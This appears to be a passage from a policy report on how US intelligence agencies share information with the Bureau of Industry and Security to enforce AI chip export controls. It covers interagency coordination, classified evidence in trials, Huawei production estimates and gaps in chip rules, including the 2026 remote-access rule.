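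On paper, then, this is the obvious place to take the NSA's report. The liaison could alert investigators to the trading company, and the center could make sure BIS's licensing officers knew about the investigation. In practice, Chung says, the center has been limited to "case deconfliction", which means checking whether agencies are investigating the same people and preventing them from getting in each other's way. (Several proposals would give it a larger role.)

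Even this limited work can be valuable. Suppose BIS agents want to search an office the broker uses in California while the FBI is trying to recruit him as an informant. A search could ruin the recruitment. If both agencies have given the center his name, its staff can put them in touch before the search.

The order, as published by Justia, gives no agency exclusive or primary authority to investigate, so the center can't simply hand the case to one of them. The agencies can work jointly or separately, as long as they coordinate through the center.

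### Joint case teams

If the agencies decide to work together, they form a team with federal prosecutors. In 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, with agents from BIS, the FBI and HSI, to support such teams. GAO listed it among BIS's enforcement initiatives in June 2025. It is unclear whether the strike force still operates as a distinct body in late 2026, but agents and prosecutors have continued to work on cases together. BIS co-led the investigation that led to the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, in which prosecutors allege a conspiracy to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

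BIS also places agents in other agencies' offices. In June 2025 it had agents in FBI offices in 14 cities and in four offices belonging to HSI or the Defense Department's criminal investigators, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). An agent who sits beside FBI colleagues may hear about a suspect much sooner than one who waits for a formal report. Chung writes that teams investigating particular companies also bring in intelligence staff, but only temporarily.

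The team investigating the trading company would use the NSA's report mainly as a lead. Prosecutors would usually avoid using it in court, because the defence could then demand to know how the NSA got the messages. The agents would look for evidence they could show a jury, such as bank records, the broker's emails or testimony from someone in the warehouse. If they found enough, prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges.

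The case also needs BIS engineers, who determine whether the servers required a licence, help agents explain the danger when they ask for a warrant, and may testify at trial. In 2025, BIS had 33 technical staff to do this for about 150 criminal investigators.

The agents are also short of time. BIS's field agents had an average of 23 cases each in 2025, while FBI and HSI agents doing similar work typically had 6 to 10. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He was asking Congress to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, so he had reason to stress the shortage, but the comparison with other agencies supports him. Even a good intelligence report on the trading company could sit unread or wait behind cases that are nearly ready for trial.

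### When the three outcomes conflict

The NSA's report can lead to a licence denial, a listing and a prosecution, but the order matters. The broker would probably hear of a denial from the manufacturer, and he would learn directly from a listing that the government knew about the trading company. He could then delete his messages and register a new company. The NSA might also lose a useful source if he changed how he communicated. Agents still collecting evidence would therefore want the other officials to wait.

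The rules allow some delay. BIS can pause the licence clock by asking the manufacturer for more information, a request routine enough that it might not alarm the broker. Defense can hold back its proposal to list the trading company, or the committee can agree unanimously to postpone the vote. But a long delay is risky because the broker may be buying from other suppliers.

In the invented case, officials might use the pause to get a warrant for the broker's email account. BIS would then refuse the licence, agents would arrest the broker when he next entered the United States, and the committee would list the trading company once the charges became public. The 64 servers would never leave the manufacturer, but the company in Shenzhen could look for another broker.

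## Where does information fail to pass between them?

The hypothetical case in Kuala Lumpur ended well because the NSA wrote a version of its report that BIS could use, someone at BIS matched it to the right application, and the other departments heard about it in time. Any of those steps can fail. Information can also fail to reach the agencies from BIS, including licence records they could use and feedback they want on whether their reports made any difference.

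Auditors and Senate staff have documented old databases at BIS and poor communication with the departments that review licences. They didn't study how the intelligence agencies deal with BIS. The public evidence on that is much weaker, because it comes mainly from what serving and former officials have told researchers or written themselves.

### Matching a report to a sale

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section requires certain senior officials who obtain information relevant to export enforcement to give it to the agencies that enforce the controls. The 2018 export-control act names the Director of National Intelligence as one of these officials. But the duty applies only to the extent that sharing is consistent with protecting intelligence sources, methods and activities, and it has no deadline. An agency worried about a source therefore has a lawful reason to withhold a report.

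When agencies do share information, the one-off emails, briefing books and calls that Chung describes are easy to lose track of. Suppose the NSA emails BIS about the Malaysian trading company in March, and the server manufacturer applies for its licence in June. Someone has to remember the email for the warning to affect the licensing decision. If the warning came in a briefing book for a senior official, the licensing officer may never have seen it, and a phone call may have left no written record.

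Chung also says that, without clear direction, the agencies will report on export controls only sporadically. He was arguing for a closer partnership, so he had reason to stress the gaps. But three years earlier, serving officials from other agencies, including intelligence agencies, made a similar complaint to CSIS, saying that BIS's outdated systems made it hard to share vital information in either direction. Neither account gives the number of reports that failed to arrive or shows whether any smuggling succeeded as a result.

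A licensing officer also needs a secure place to read the report. BIS handles applications on an unclassified system, so she would need a clearance and a computer on a classified network to read even the NSA's secret version. The top-secret version would usually require a different network and a more tightly protected room. Chung writes that BIS needs more secure facilities and classified workstations, but doesn't say how many it has. CSIS also thought in 2022 that BIS would have to pay for more classified space if it hired more enforcement staff.

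### What BIS's computers can find

Reports that reach BIS can still be hard to find again. CSIS interviewed more than 50 officials, executives and technology experts, and several described a trade database so unreliable that running the same search twice in a row could return different records. One interviewee said enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

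*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides firmer evidence, because BIS demonstrated its systems to the subcommittee's staff in August 2024. The main systems dated from 2006. In the licensing system, officers could search for only one company at a time, and some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company that BIS had recorded as "Incorporated". A search could miss the Malaysian trading company in the same way if its name ended in "Sdn. Bhd." in one record and "Sendirian Berhad" in another. To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches, copied the results into spreadsheets and compared them.

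BIS's investigators kept case files in a separate system that didn't let them search the text inside documents. Suppose an agent had saved a bank statement showing that the Shenzhen company paid the trading company's rent. A colleague who searched for the Shenzhen company wouldn't find the statement unless the name appeared in the file's title or another searchable field.

The subcommittee's majority staff wrote the report, but the minority didn't challenge any of it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. Some of these faults may have been fixed, since the demonstration is more than two years old and BIS told GAO in 2025 that it was making incremental improvements as money allowed.

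The subcommittee also found problems that better searches wouldn't have solved. It was investigating how American chips ended up in Russian weapons, and public reports had already identified Armenia and Georgia as transit routes. Exports to Armenia by four large American chip companies were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021. Yet BIS carried out only five Russia-related end-use checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia. The subcommittee attributed this largely to a lack of money.

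The staff report was more critical of BIS for letting companies design their own compliance programmes. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. BIS told the staff that voluntary cooperation worked better than detailed rules. Most of the chips were much cheaper and more common than AI chips, so the scale of the smuggling may not be comparable. But with AI chips too, an NSA warning about a Malaysian reseller would be of limited use if BIS had nobody to send there.

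### What other departments can't see

Intelligence that reaches BIS may not reach the other departments that review export licence applications. GAO found that these departments had trouble getting BIS's reports on foreign companies, which are where BIS would put much of what it learned from the NSA. GAO interviewed officials at BIS, Defense, Energy and State between February 2024 and June 2025 and compared their procedures with federal standards for communication. Its review didn't cover the intelligence agencies or test whether better information would have changed particular licence decisions.

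Information fails to pass between the agencies partly because BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while Defense, Energy and State make their recommendations in a classified one. The reports on foreign companies are on a separate website, and only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy can open it.

Some reviewers told GAO that they had at times got around this by recommending against a licence just to start a formal dispute, because everyone involved then receives more information. A State official with no objection to the Malaysian sale might oppose it to find out what was worrying Defense. This takes time and makes the dispute figures harder to interpret, since some recorded disagreements may have been requests for information.

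BIS and Defense each thought the other could do more to share information. Defense officials said their classified system was supposed to be the official database for every department, but BIS didn't use it that way. BIS replied that Defense would have to add any information-sharing features to that system. BIS also suggested changing its own system so that documents would transfer automatically, or building a classified portal for all the reviewers.

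### Who is allowed to know

Suppose the NSA produces only the top-secret version of its report. A licensing officer with a lower clearance might hear that there is "a concern" about the trading company, but she couldn't weigh that against the company's tidy paperwork. The NSA could lower the report's classification, which usually means removing anything that points to the source. But if the new version contains only the conclusion that the company is probably a front, she will have to decide how far to trust it without seeing the evidence.

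The manufacturer is even less likely to see the report. Congress anticipated this problem in the 2018 act, which lets the president set up a system for giving companies information to help them comply, in classified form where appropriate, and issue security clearances to the people responsible for compliance. President Trump delegated those powers to the Commerce Secretary that November. A cleared compliance officer could learn about the trading company, but she couldn't tell her sales staff or a factory in Taiwan why she wanted to cancel the order.

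An unclassified warning would reach more people and could also change the manufacturer's legal position. BIS's rules treat a company as knowing about a violation if it was aware of a high probability that one would occur, and a knowing violation can bring a higher penalty. A BIS official told the Senate staff that when an end-use check goes badly, agents visit the exporter, even one that broke the rules unwittingly, and try to "knowledge them up". An exporter that then sells to the same buyer again can't easily claim it didn't know.

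The strength of that threat depends on BIS's willingness to act on it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised BIS for bringing too few charges for knowing violations. According to Miller & Chevalier, the subcommittee noted that BIS had never brought an enforcement action against a company on the high-probability theory. Exporters may also be hearing from the government less often. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

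Foreign officials can be in the best position to act on a warning. If the servers had already reached Malaysia, customs officers there might be able to stop them before they left for China. But American agencies mark many reports as not to be shared with any foreign government, and the NSA would have to approve a version for Malaysia. Malaysia is also outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Chung writes that even within that group, intelligence-sharing on AI is narrow and irregular.

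In an October 2025 letter to Commerce, Senator Tom Cotton suggested that the United States share information, where appropriate, to help Malaysia find out who really owned its new data-centre companies (Cotton, 2025). The letter doesn't show that Commerce had refused to help. Some of what Malaysia would need, such as company records or a list of warning signs, isn't secret.

### Secrets in court

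The NSA may be most reluctant to share when a report could lead to a trial. Using the report only as a lead doesn't completely remove the intercepts from the case. The broker's lawyers can ask for evidence the government holds that would help him, and some of it may be in the NSA's files.

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to manage graymail, in which defendants who know secrets threaten to reveal them in court unless prosecutors drop the charges. The act lets a judge settle most arguments about classified evidence before trial.

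Prosecutors can first show the classified material to the judge without the defence present, and may ask to withhold some of it or give the defence a summary instead. Courts generally consider whether the material would help the defendant. If the broker knows classified information and wants to use it in his defence, he must tell the prosecutors in advance. The judge holds a hearing, closed if necessary, to decide what is relevant and admissible. The government can offer to replace a classified document with a summary or an admission of certain facts, and the judge must accept this if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself.

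Suppose that in one of the intercepted messages, the broker tells a colleague that the servers are for a Malaysian university. Prosecutors have to prove that he broke the law wilfully, so the message could help him a great deal. They might offer a summary that gives the date and his description of the buyer as a university. But if he said this to only one person, he could work out from the summary which conversation the NSA had intercepted.

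If the judge rejected the summary as inadequate, the government would have to disclose the message or have the Attorney General formally object. After an objection, the judge would normally dismiss the charges, though she could impose a milder remedy, such as dropping one count or deciding a disputed fact in the broker's favour. The government can appeal before the trial goes ahead. An intelligence agency that foresees this choice may prefer not to give investigators the report.

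The act doesn't allow prosecutors to convict a defendant with evidence he can't see. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge had violated a defendant's constitutional rights by letting the jury read classified documents in full when the defendant had seen only edited copies. The court still upheld the conviction because of the other evidence.

BIS can impose a civil penalty without a jury, but it must offer the company a formal hearing. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 covers only criminal cases, but BIS's rules let the administrative judge restrict access to classified material, or order an unclassified summary if the company needs one to respond. BIS needn't prove that the company knew about the violation, but it does need evidence that a violation happened. A licence denial or an Entity List notice can give much less detail, so intelligence about the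 company is more useful for stopping a sale than for punishing one.

### What BIS could give the agencies

BIS holds information that would be hard for an intelligence agency to get elsewhere. A licence application might give the NSA an email address to look for in the messages it already collects. If BIS told imagery analysts that a data centre had ordered 500 servers, they would know roughly how large a power supply to expect. Even a refused application shows what somebody was trying to buy.

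A newer provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, calls for reports to congressional committees that list the applicant, the item, the end user's name and location, the estimated value and the decision. The reports also cover the date, place and result of end-use checks. If BIS can prepare this list for Congress, it should be able to prepare one for intelligence analysts without great technical difficulty.

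Companies give BIS these details on the understanding that it will protect them. In an old lawsuit over licence records, published by Justia, Commerce explained that it had promised exporters confidentiality and that even the names of licence holders could help their competitors. The 2018 act continues that protection at 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), but its strictness depends on who is asking:

| Who wants the information | What the act provides |
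|---|---|
| The public | BIS must withhold it unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest |
| Congress | The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand it, but the committee must normally keep it confidential |
| Agencies that enforce export controls | They must exchange what they need for enforcement, while protecting law-enforcement sources and methods |
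| Other agencies | BIS may share licensing and enforcement information "on a case-by-case basis" |

The confidentiality clause therefore lets BIS give the CIA or the NSA the file on the Malaysian trading company, but this section of the law doesn't require it to, because those agencies don't enforce export controls. Intelligence officials, however, must send BIS relevant information unless a source needs protection. The FBI is in a better position to get information from BIS because it investigates export violations as well as collecting intelligence.

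A standing feed would be harder to justify. If BIS sent the NSA every chip application involving Malaysia each week, a lawyer could object that nobody was considering them case by case, and another might answer that BIS had treated the whole programme as one case. The act doesn't define the term. GAO points out that the act elsewhere calls for "seamless access" to export-control information among national security agencies, which supports the broader reading. But that is a general policy statement, and a cautious official would probably give more weight to the specific clause. The act's sharing rules also exclude information protected by census law, and tax records can be shared only as tax law allows.

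### Intelligence about Americans

Licence files contain a lot of information about American companies, so another set of rules applies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, remains the main presidential order on what intelligence agencies may do. It gives special protection to "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. An American server manufacturer is therefore a US person, while a Malaysian company that buys from it normally isn't, even if an American owns some of its shares.

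The order lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share certain kinds of information about US persons, including foreign intelligence about companies, under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. But agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The NSA could justify holding BIS's information on the trading company with little difficulty, but a file about the manufacturer's other American customers would be much harder to justify.

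Under these rules, the NSA would often replace the manufacturer's name in a report to BIS with something like "a US server company". BIS would then know that someone was trying to divert servers, but not which pending application to stop. An official with a good reason can ask for the name, and the NSA can release it if, for example, readers need it to understand the intelligence or it is evidence of a crime. Asking adds a delay while the time limit for reviewing the licence application is running.

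BIS's investigators may also be able to get help with foreigners abroad. A separate law lets intelligence agencies collect information outside the United States about people who aren't US persons when a law-enforcement agency designated by the Attorney General requests it. This could cover the broker in Kuala Lumpur but not an American partner in California.

Even lawful sharing might make companies less open. Chung warns that exporters may suspect intelligence agencies of misusing their confidential information and become slower to report possible violations. He offers no example of a company that has done so. But BIS relies on those reports for tips, so it has reason to explain to exporters what it shares and why.

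### Finding out what happened next

If the NSA sends BIS a report about a sale and hears nothing back, it can't tell whether BIS stopped the sale, found the buyer to be honest or never read the report. The NSA then has little basis for correcting a mistake or deciding whether another report is worth the effort. No published audit has measured how often BIS gives intelligence agencies feedback on their reports.

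The closest documented example concerns the Defense Department. Departments often agree to a sale only if the licence includes certain conditions. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them, without consulting Defense. The officials found out only when they searched old licences for precedents while reviewing new applications.

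BIS disputed part of this account. It said it had kept conditions on two of the licences and removed them from the other five. On three of those five, the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and on the other two they dealt with items or uses that weren't part of the sale. BIS was following a 2014 memorandum, but Defense said leaders on both sides agreed that it didn't allow BIS to act alone. Officials at State and Energy also said the memorandum had caused misunderstandings.

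Seven licences are a tiny share of the tens of thousands BIS processes each year, and Defense chose the examples, so they don't show how common the problem was or whether any of the goods were diverted. But suppose the NSA's report had persuaded the committee to approve only 16 of the 64 servers at first and the rest after an inspection. If BIS dropped that condition as unnecessary, Defense and the NSA might not notice until the servers had shipped.

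BIS said it agreed in 2023 to take such disagreements back to the other departments. GAO wasn't convinced this would be enough, because in Defense's examples the departments had already been through the dispute process. GAO recommended that BIS consult the departments before changing their conditions and agree on new written guidance. It also recommended giving reviewers access to all relevant information on each application and drawing up a long-term staffing plan.

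Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations in 2025, but that December it told GAO it didn't plan to respond to them any further. GAO still considers them valid and lists them as open.

None of the four would require BIS to report back to the intelligence agencies, though it has plenty to tell them. BIS officials told the Senate staff that in about a quarter of end-use checks, they find a violation or false information, or can't confirm what happened to the goods. If that share held for the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, around 460 raised doubts about a foreign company. The roughly 1,380 favourable results could be just as useful to an analyst who had suspected one of the companies checked.

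## How could intelligence improve the writing of chip rules?

The NSA's report on the Malaysian trading company could stop one sale. Officials writing a rule need different intelligence, because the rule will govern thousands of sales, including kinds that nobody has tried yet. They need to know how common such trading companies are, what Chinese buyers would do without American chips, and how those buyers would respond to a new restriction, but rarely who owns a particular company.

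Agencies can share some of this more easily than a tip. A report that names a broker may help identify whoever informed on him, while an estimate of how many chips leave Malaysia for China each year draws on many sources and reveals little about any one of them. But estimates are harder to check. BIS can find out within weeks whether a warehouse holds the servers it should, while officials may argue about Chinese chip production for years.

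### What a rule-writer has to judge

A chip rule depends on four judgements:

| Judgement | What officials can learn openly | What intelligence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips to restrict | Published specifications and performance tests | Which chips Chinese laboratories use for military work or their best AI models |
| Which countries to cover | Trade figures, court cases, new data centres | What share of the chips goes on to China, and whether local officials know |
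| Which users to cover | Company registers and annual reports | Hidden owners, hidden customers, and work for the armed forces |
| How fast buyers and sellers will adapt | Product announcements and prices | Plans to stockpile, order redesigned chips or rent abroad |

Adaptation is the hardest to judge because the rule changes how people behave. One approach is adversarial analysis, often called red-teaming, in which analysts play the part of a chip company or a Chinese buyer and look for the easiest way around a draft rule before BIS issues it.

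### What section 1758 requires

Congress requires the use of intelligence in one part of this work. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817) requires a regular process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain older lists don't already cover. The departments involved must draw on classified information, including relevant information from the Director of National Intelligence, and on public sources, reviews of foreign investment and BIS's outside advisers. They must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how a control would affect American research, and whether controls keep the technology from spreading.

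Once the departments have identified a technology, Commerce must control its export and, with some exceptions, require a licence for exports to any country under a US arms embargo. When a company applies for a licence, Commerce must take into account what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat from that sale, and the Director must provide the information if the Commerce Secretary asks. These duties are much firmer than the general rule that licensing officers review whatever intelligence is available.

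AI chips don't appear among the section 1758 controls on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Emerging Technology Division* page. The page lists 46 controls that the United States agreed with other countries and one that it imposed alone. The latter covered software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images, and expired in January 2023. The closest to AI chips are controls from August 2022 on software for designing circuits with a newer type of transistor, and on two materials for making semiconductors. As Akin Gump explained in 2018, BIS can also control items on wider grounds, without using the section 1758 process.

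Section 1758 therefore doesn't require the Director to answer the Commerce Secretary's questions about an application to sell H200s to China. The Secretary can still ask, and the Director can still help, but this depends more on their working relationship. BIS has some relevant experience, because its Emerging Technology Division uses all-source intelligence and trade data to assess how mature a technology is and whether other countries can supply it. A chip rule raises much the same questions.

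BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the first chip rule in spring 2022, after receiving information from the National Security Council in January. They consulted semiconductor experts at the Energy Department and an advisory committee with members from industry, and six other departments reviewed the draft. GAO didn't list ODNI among the reviewers, but the drafters may still have received intelligence, since the National Security Council and the reviewing departments could all draw on intelligence agencies.

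### Chips that fitted under the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip's export to China only if its total processing performance, or TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP was 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions and exporters needed a licence. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It could calculate just as fast, but it met only one of the two conditions, so exporters could sell it without a licence. Nvidia later made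 a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

Nvidia did this openly and legally, and a red team could have predicted it from the draft rule and a data sheet. Because the draft joined the two conditions with "and", a company could avoid the rule by making a chip that failed just one of them. It could do that by slowing the connection or by cutting the A100's processing performance by 4%, which would have brought its TPP down to 4,792.

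Secret intelligence could have given BIS a better sense of how much the gap would matter, for example by revealing how many A800s Chinese companies planned to order or how well their engineers could work around slower connections. BIS may also have seen the gap and accepted it. Connections matter most when thousands of chips work together, as they do in a supercomputer, and American companies would have lost more sales under a stricter limit.

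BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and adding limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP low enough to escape the controls. By then, Chinese companies had had a year to buy A800s and H800s. BIS told GAO that it had put the 2022 rule into force before taking comments partly to prevent stockpiling, and the gap undermined that purpose.

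Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was below one of the new limits, which began at 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below another, which began at 3.2. It calculated far more slowly than an H100, but its faster memory made it useful for running finished AI models.

Any numerical limit encourages this, because a chip just below the limit can be worth far more in China than one just above it. Watching the chips just below the limit would be more practical than restricting any chip "suited to" advanced AI, which would leave exporters struggling to know what they could sell. Since 2023, companies have been able to sell some of these chips to China without a licence if they notify BIS first and it doesn't object within 25 days. BIS had received 66 such notifications by the time of GAO's December 2024 report. BIS learns early from the notifications what companies are designing,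 and intelligence could show what the Chinese buyers do with the chips.

A red team in 2022 might also have found ways around the rule that didn't involve redesigning an American chip. A Chinese company could buy fast memory separately for its own chips, have a foreign factory make its chips under another company's name, buy chips through a subsidiary, or rent them. BIS responded to these one at a time. It restricted the memory in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) and the next month published guidance for chip factories on confirming that a customer's design didn't exceed the limits (Federal Register, 2025). It issued the guidance on subsidiaries in May 2026 and the rule on renting in November.

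The guidance on subsidiaries led to an argument in which Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap at all, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A red team would have been useful there too, because exporters' misunderstanding of a rule can do as much damage as deliberate smuggling.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Nvidia publishes what its chips can do, but Huawei has good reason to hide how many it can make. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), that Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China, according to the news report *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already used the 200,000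 figure, and when Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether it was the government's formal estimate, Kessler confirmed that it was for Huawei (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

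Analysts could build such an estimate from the factory upwards. Chipmakers print many processors on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, and only some of them work. With invented numbers, suppose factories process 30,000 wafers a year for Huawei, each wafer holds 70 processors, and 20% of those work:

30,000 × 70 × 0.20 = 420,000 working processors

If each finished chip contains two processors, Huawei can make 210,000 chips. But if the factories process 37,500 wafers and half of the processors work, it can make about 656,000. Memory could also limit production. If each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Huawei has only 1.6 million stacks, it can't finish more than 200,000 chips, however many processors the factories make.

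Satellite images might show that a factory had expanded, but not how many of its processors worked. To learn that, an agency would probably need a source in the factory, an intercepted production report or a large sample of finished chips. It would also have to count any processors that a factory outside China had made for a front company.

The argument over selling American chips to China partly depends on this result. Supporters of sales argue that if the United States refuses, Chinese companies will buy from Huawei instead, which can spend the money on better chips. Opponents answer that Huawei can't make enough chips, so every American chip adds to China's computing power. Both sides can quote Kessler, opponents for his figure of 200,000 and supporters for his warning that China is catching up.

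In another invented example, Chinese companies want as much computing power as 1.2 million Huawei chips would provide. They prefer American chips when they can get them. The United States is considering whether to let them buy 300,000 H200s, each worth two Huawei chips. The table counts everything in Huawei chips:

| Huawei can make | China's supply without the sale | China's supply with the sale | Computing power added | Sales lost by Huawei |
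|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

If Huawei can make only 200,000 chips, the sale quadruples China's supply and takes no sales from Huawei, so an official who wants to slow Chinese AI would refuse it. If Huawei can make 1.5 million, refusing the sale gives Huawei more business and doesn't reduce China's computing power. In the middle case, the official has to decide whether taking 200,000 sales from Huawei is worth giving China 400,000 chips' worth of extra computing power, and better intelligence won't settle that question.

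The example is simpler than the real market. Companies would probably use more computing power if they had a wider choice of chips, so sales would add some computing power even in the bottom row. The Chinese government could also make companies buy from Huawei. And an official has to consider several years at once, because Huawei could use this year's sales to expand next year's production.

American policy changed several times during this argument. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for H20s going to China. In July, a month after Kessler gave his estimate of Huawei's output in testimony, it said it would grant them. In December the president announced that he would allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. Either officials had learned something they didn't publish, or the estimate didn't decide the policy.

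By July 2026, six months after moving the H200 to case-by-case review, BIS had approved about $10 billion worth of licences for China, but Kessler told a House committee that companies had shipped very few of the chips (Legis1 (2026)). The licences could matter a great deal if companies use them. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $50,000 each, $10 billion would buy 200,000 to 333,000 H200s, at least as many as the number of chips Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to the Associated Press (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

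Other estimates can be made from public information. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, used public data and companies' product plans to argue that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith gave export controls much of the credit. But this comparison is between individual chips, and China could partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so it still matters how many Huawei can produce.

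### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, BIS closed a gap that it had created itself. It had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it couldn't buy. Officials didn't need intelligence to know that this was possible, though intelligence might have shown how many companies were doing it. By the time BIS acted, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

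The remote-access control sets its limit at 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. The same limit covers several data centres if they are "linked", meaning they share work and data as one system. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

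The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. If a designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips, the factory or packaging company has fewer ways to show that the design falls outside the controls. (The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.)

The rule's country-based licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters must file monthly reports to supply American companies there without a licence, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't require the Commerce Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence, even though the choice depends on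 how much smuggling there is in each country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it chose the five countries because they had "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It gave no country-by-country account of the evidence, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). There is a good deal of public evidence for Malaysia and Singapore, including the servers stopped at Kuala Lumpur's airport and the fraud charges in Singapore. The case for Brazil is much less obvious. C4ADS traced restricted chips to China through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, but the last two are not among the five. BIS may have good reasons for its choices. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries, and officials may have classified evidence about Brazil.

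It would help to know whether BIS's "higher-than-normal risk" refers to the number of chips smuggled to China through a country or to the share of that country's imports that are smuggled there. The phrase sounds like a share, but BIS could have meant either. Suppose one country imports 100,000 AI chips and smugglers send 5,000 of them to China, while another imports 2,000 and smugglers send on 400. More smuggled chips come through the first country, but a chip sent to the second is four times as likely to end up in China. A rule meant to reduce the total should start with the first country, while a licensing officer looking at a single order should worry more about the second. Trade records can provide the number of imports, and intelligence would be most useful for estimating how many chips leave again.

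The remote-access limit deserves the same kind of red-teaming that the 2022 limits needed. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s in each of four unlinked data centres that have no other Chinese customers. Each centre would supply about 11.9 million TPP, just below the limit, so the company would get the use of 3,000 H100s without triggering the new control. Training one large model across the four sites would be difficult because the chips would need to exchange data constantly, but the company could still run finished models or do many smaller experiments. Legitimate operators will also take the limit into account. Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

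The exemption for recommender systems could be another way around the rule. A customer might rent 2,000 chips to recommend videos and then use some of them to train a language model at night. The data centre's owner might not notice, and BIS almost certainly wouldn't. An intelligence agency that could read the customer's messages might find out. It might also discover that the customers in four separate data centres had the same parent company. BIS would benefit from asking for such reporting now, while it is still taking comments on the rule.

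The rule is also unusual because of who wrote it. According to GAO's account of the earlier chip rules, only Commerce drafted them, and the other departments reviewed its work. BIS announced that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

This could have improved the use of intelligence, because Treasury has its own intelligence office, which BIS lacks, and the National Security Council can get answers from any agency. But BIS still has to run the system. If the reasons for including Brazil are in a classified Treasury paper, a BIS licensing officer may not know what kind of Brazilian buyer to look out for. The reasons are also harder to judge because the rule came days after the Megaspeed scandal had put the administration under pressure to act.

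### When the evidence is secret

Senior officials can release estimates that help their case and leave unhelpful ones classified. They can also choose the measure that suits them. The same week Kessler told Congress how few AI chips Huawei could make, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was only three to six months behind in AI. The White House later clarified what he was referring to. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because a country can be close behind in AI models and much further behind in making chips. But supporters and opponents of selling chips to China could each find an official figure to quote.

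Kessler had reasons to give a low figure for Huawei, which suggested that BIS's controls were working, and to warn about China's progress, which suggested that the bureau needed its budget. Both statements may well have been right. But such estimates would be easier to trust if the agencies gave a range instead of only an upper limit, said how confident they were, and recorded any serious disagreement before officials chose a policy. The agencies could then compare the estimate with what happened. Now that 2025 is over, analysts should have a much better idea of whether Huawei made fewer than 200,000 chips that year.

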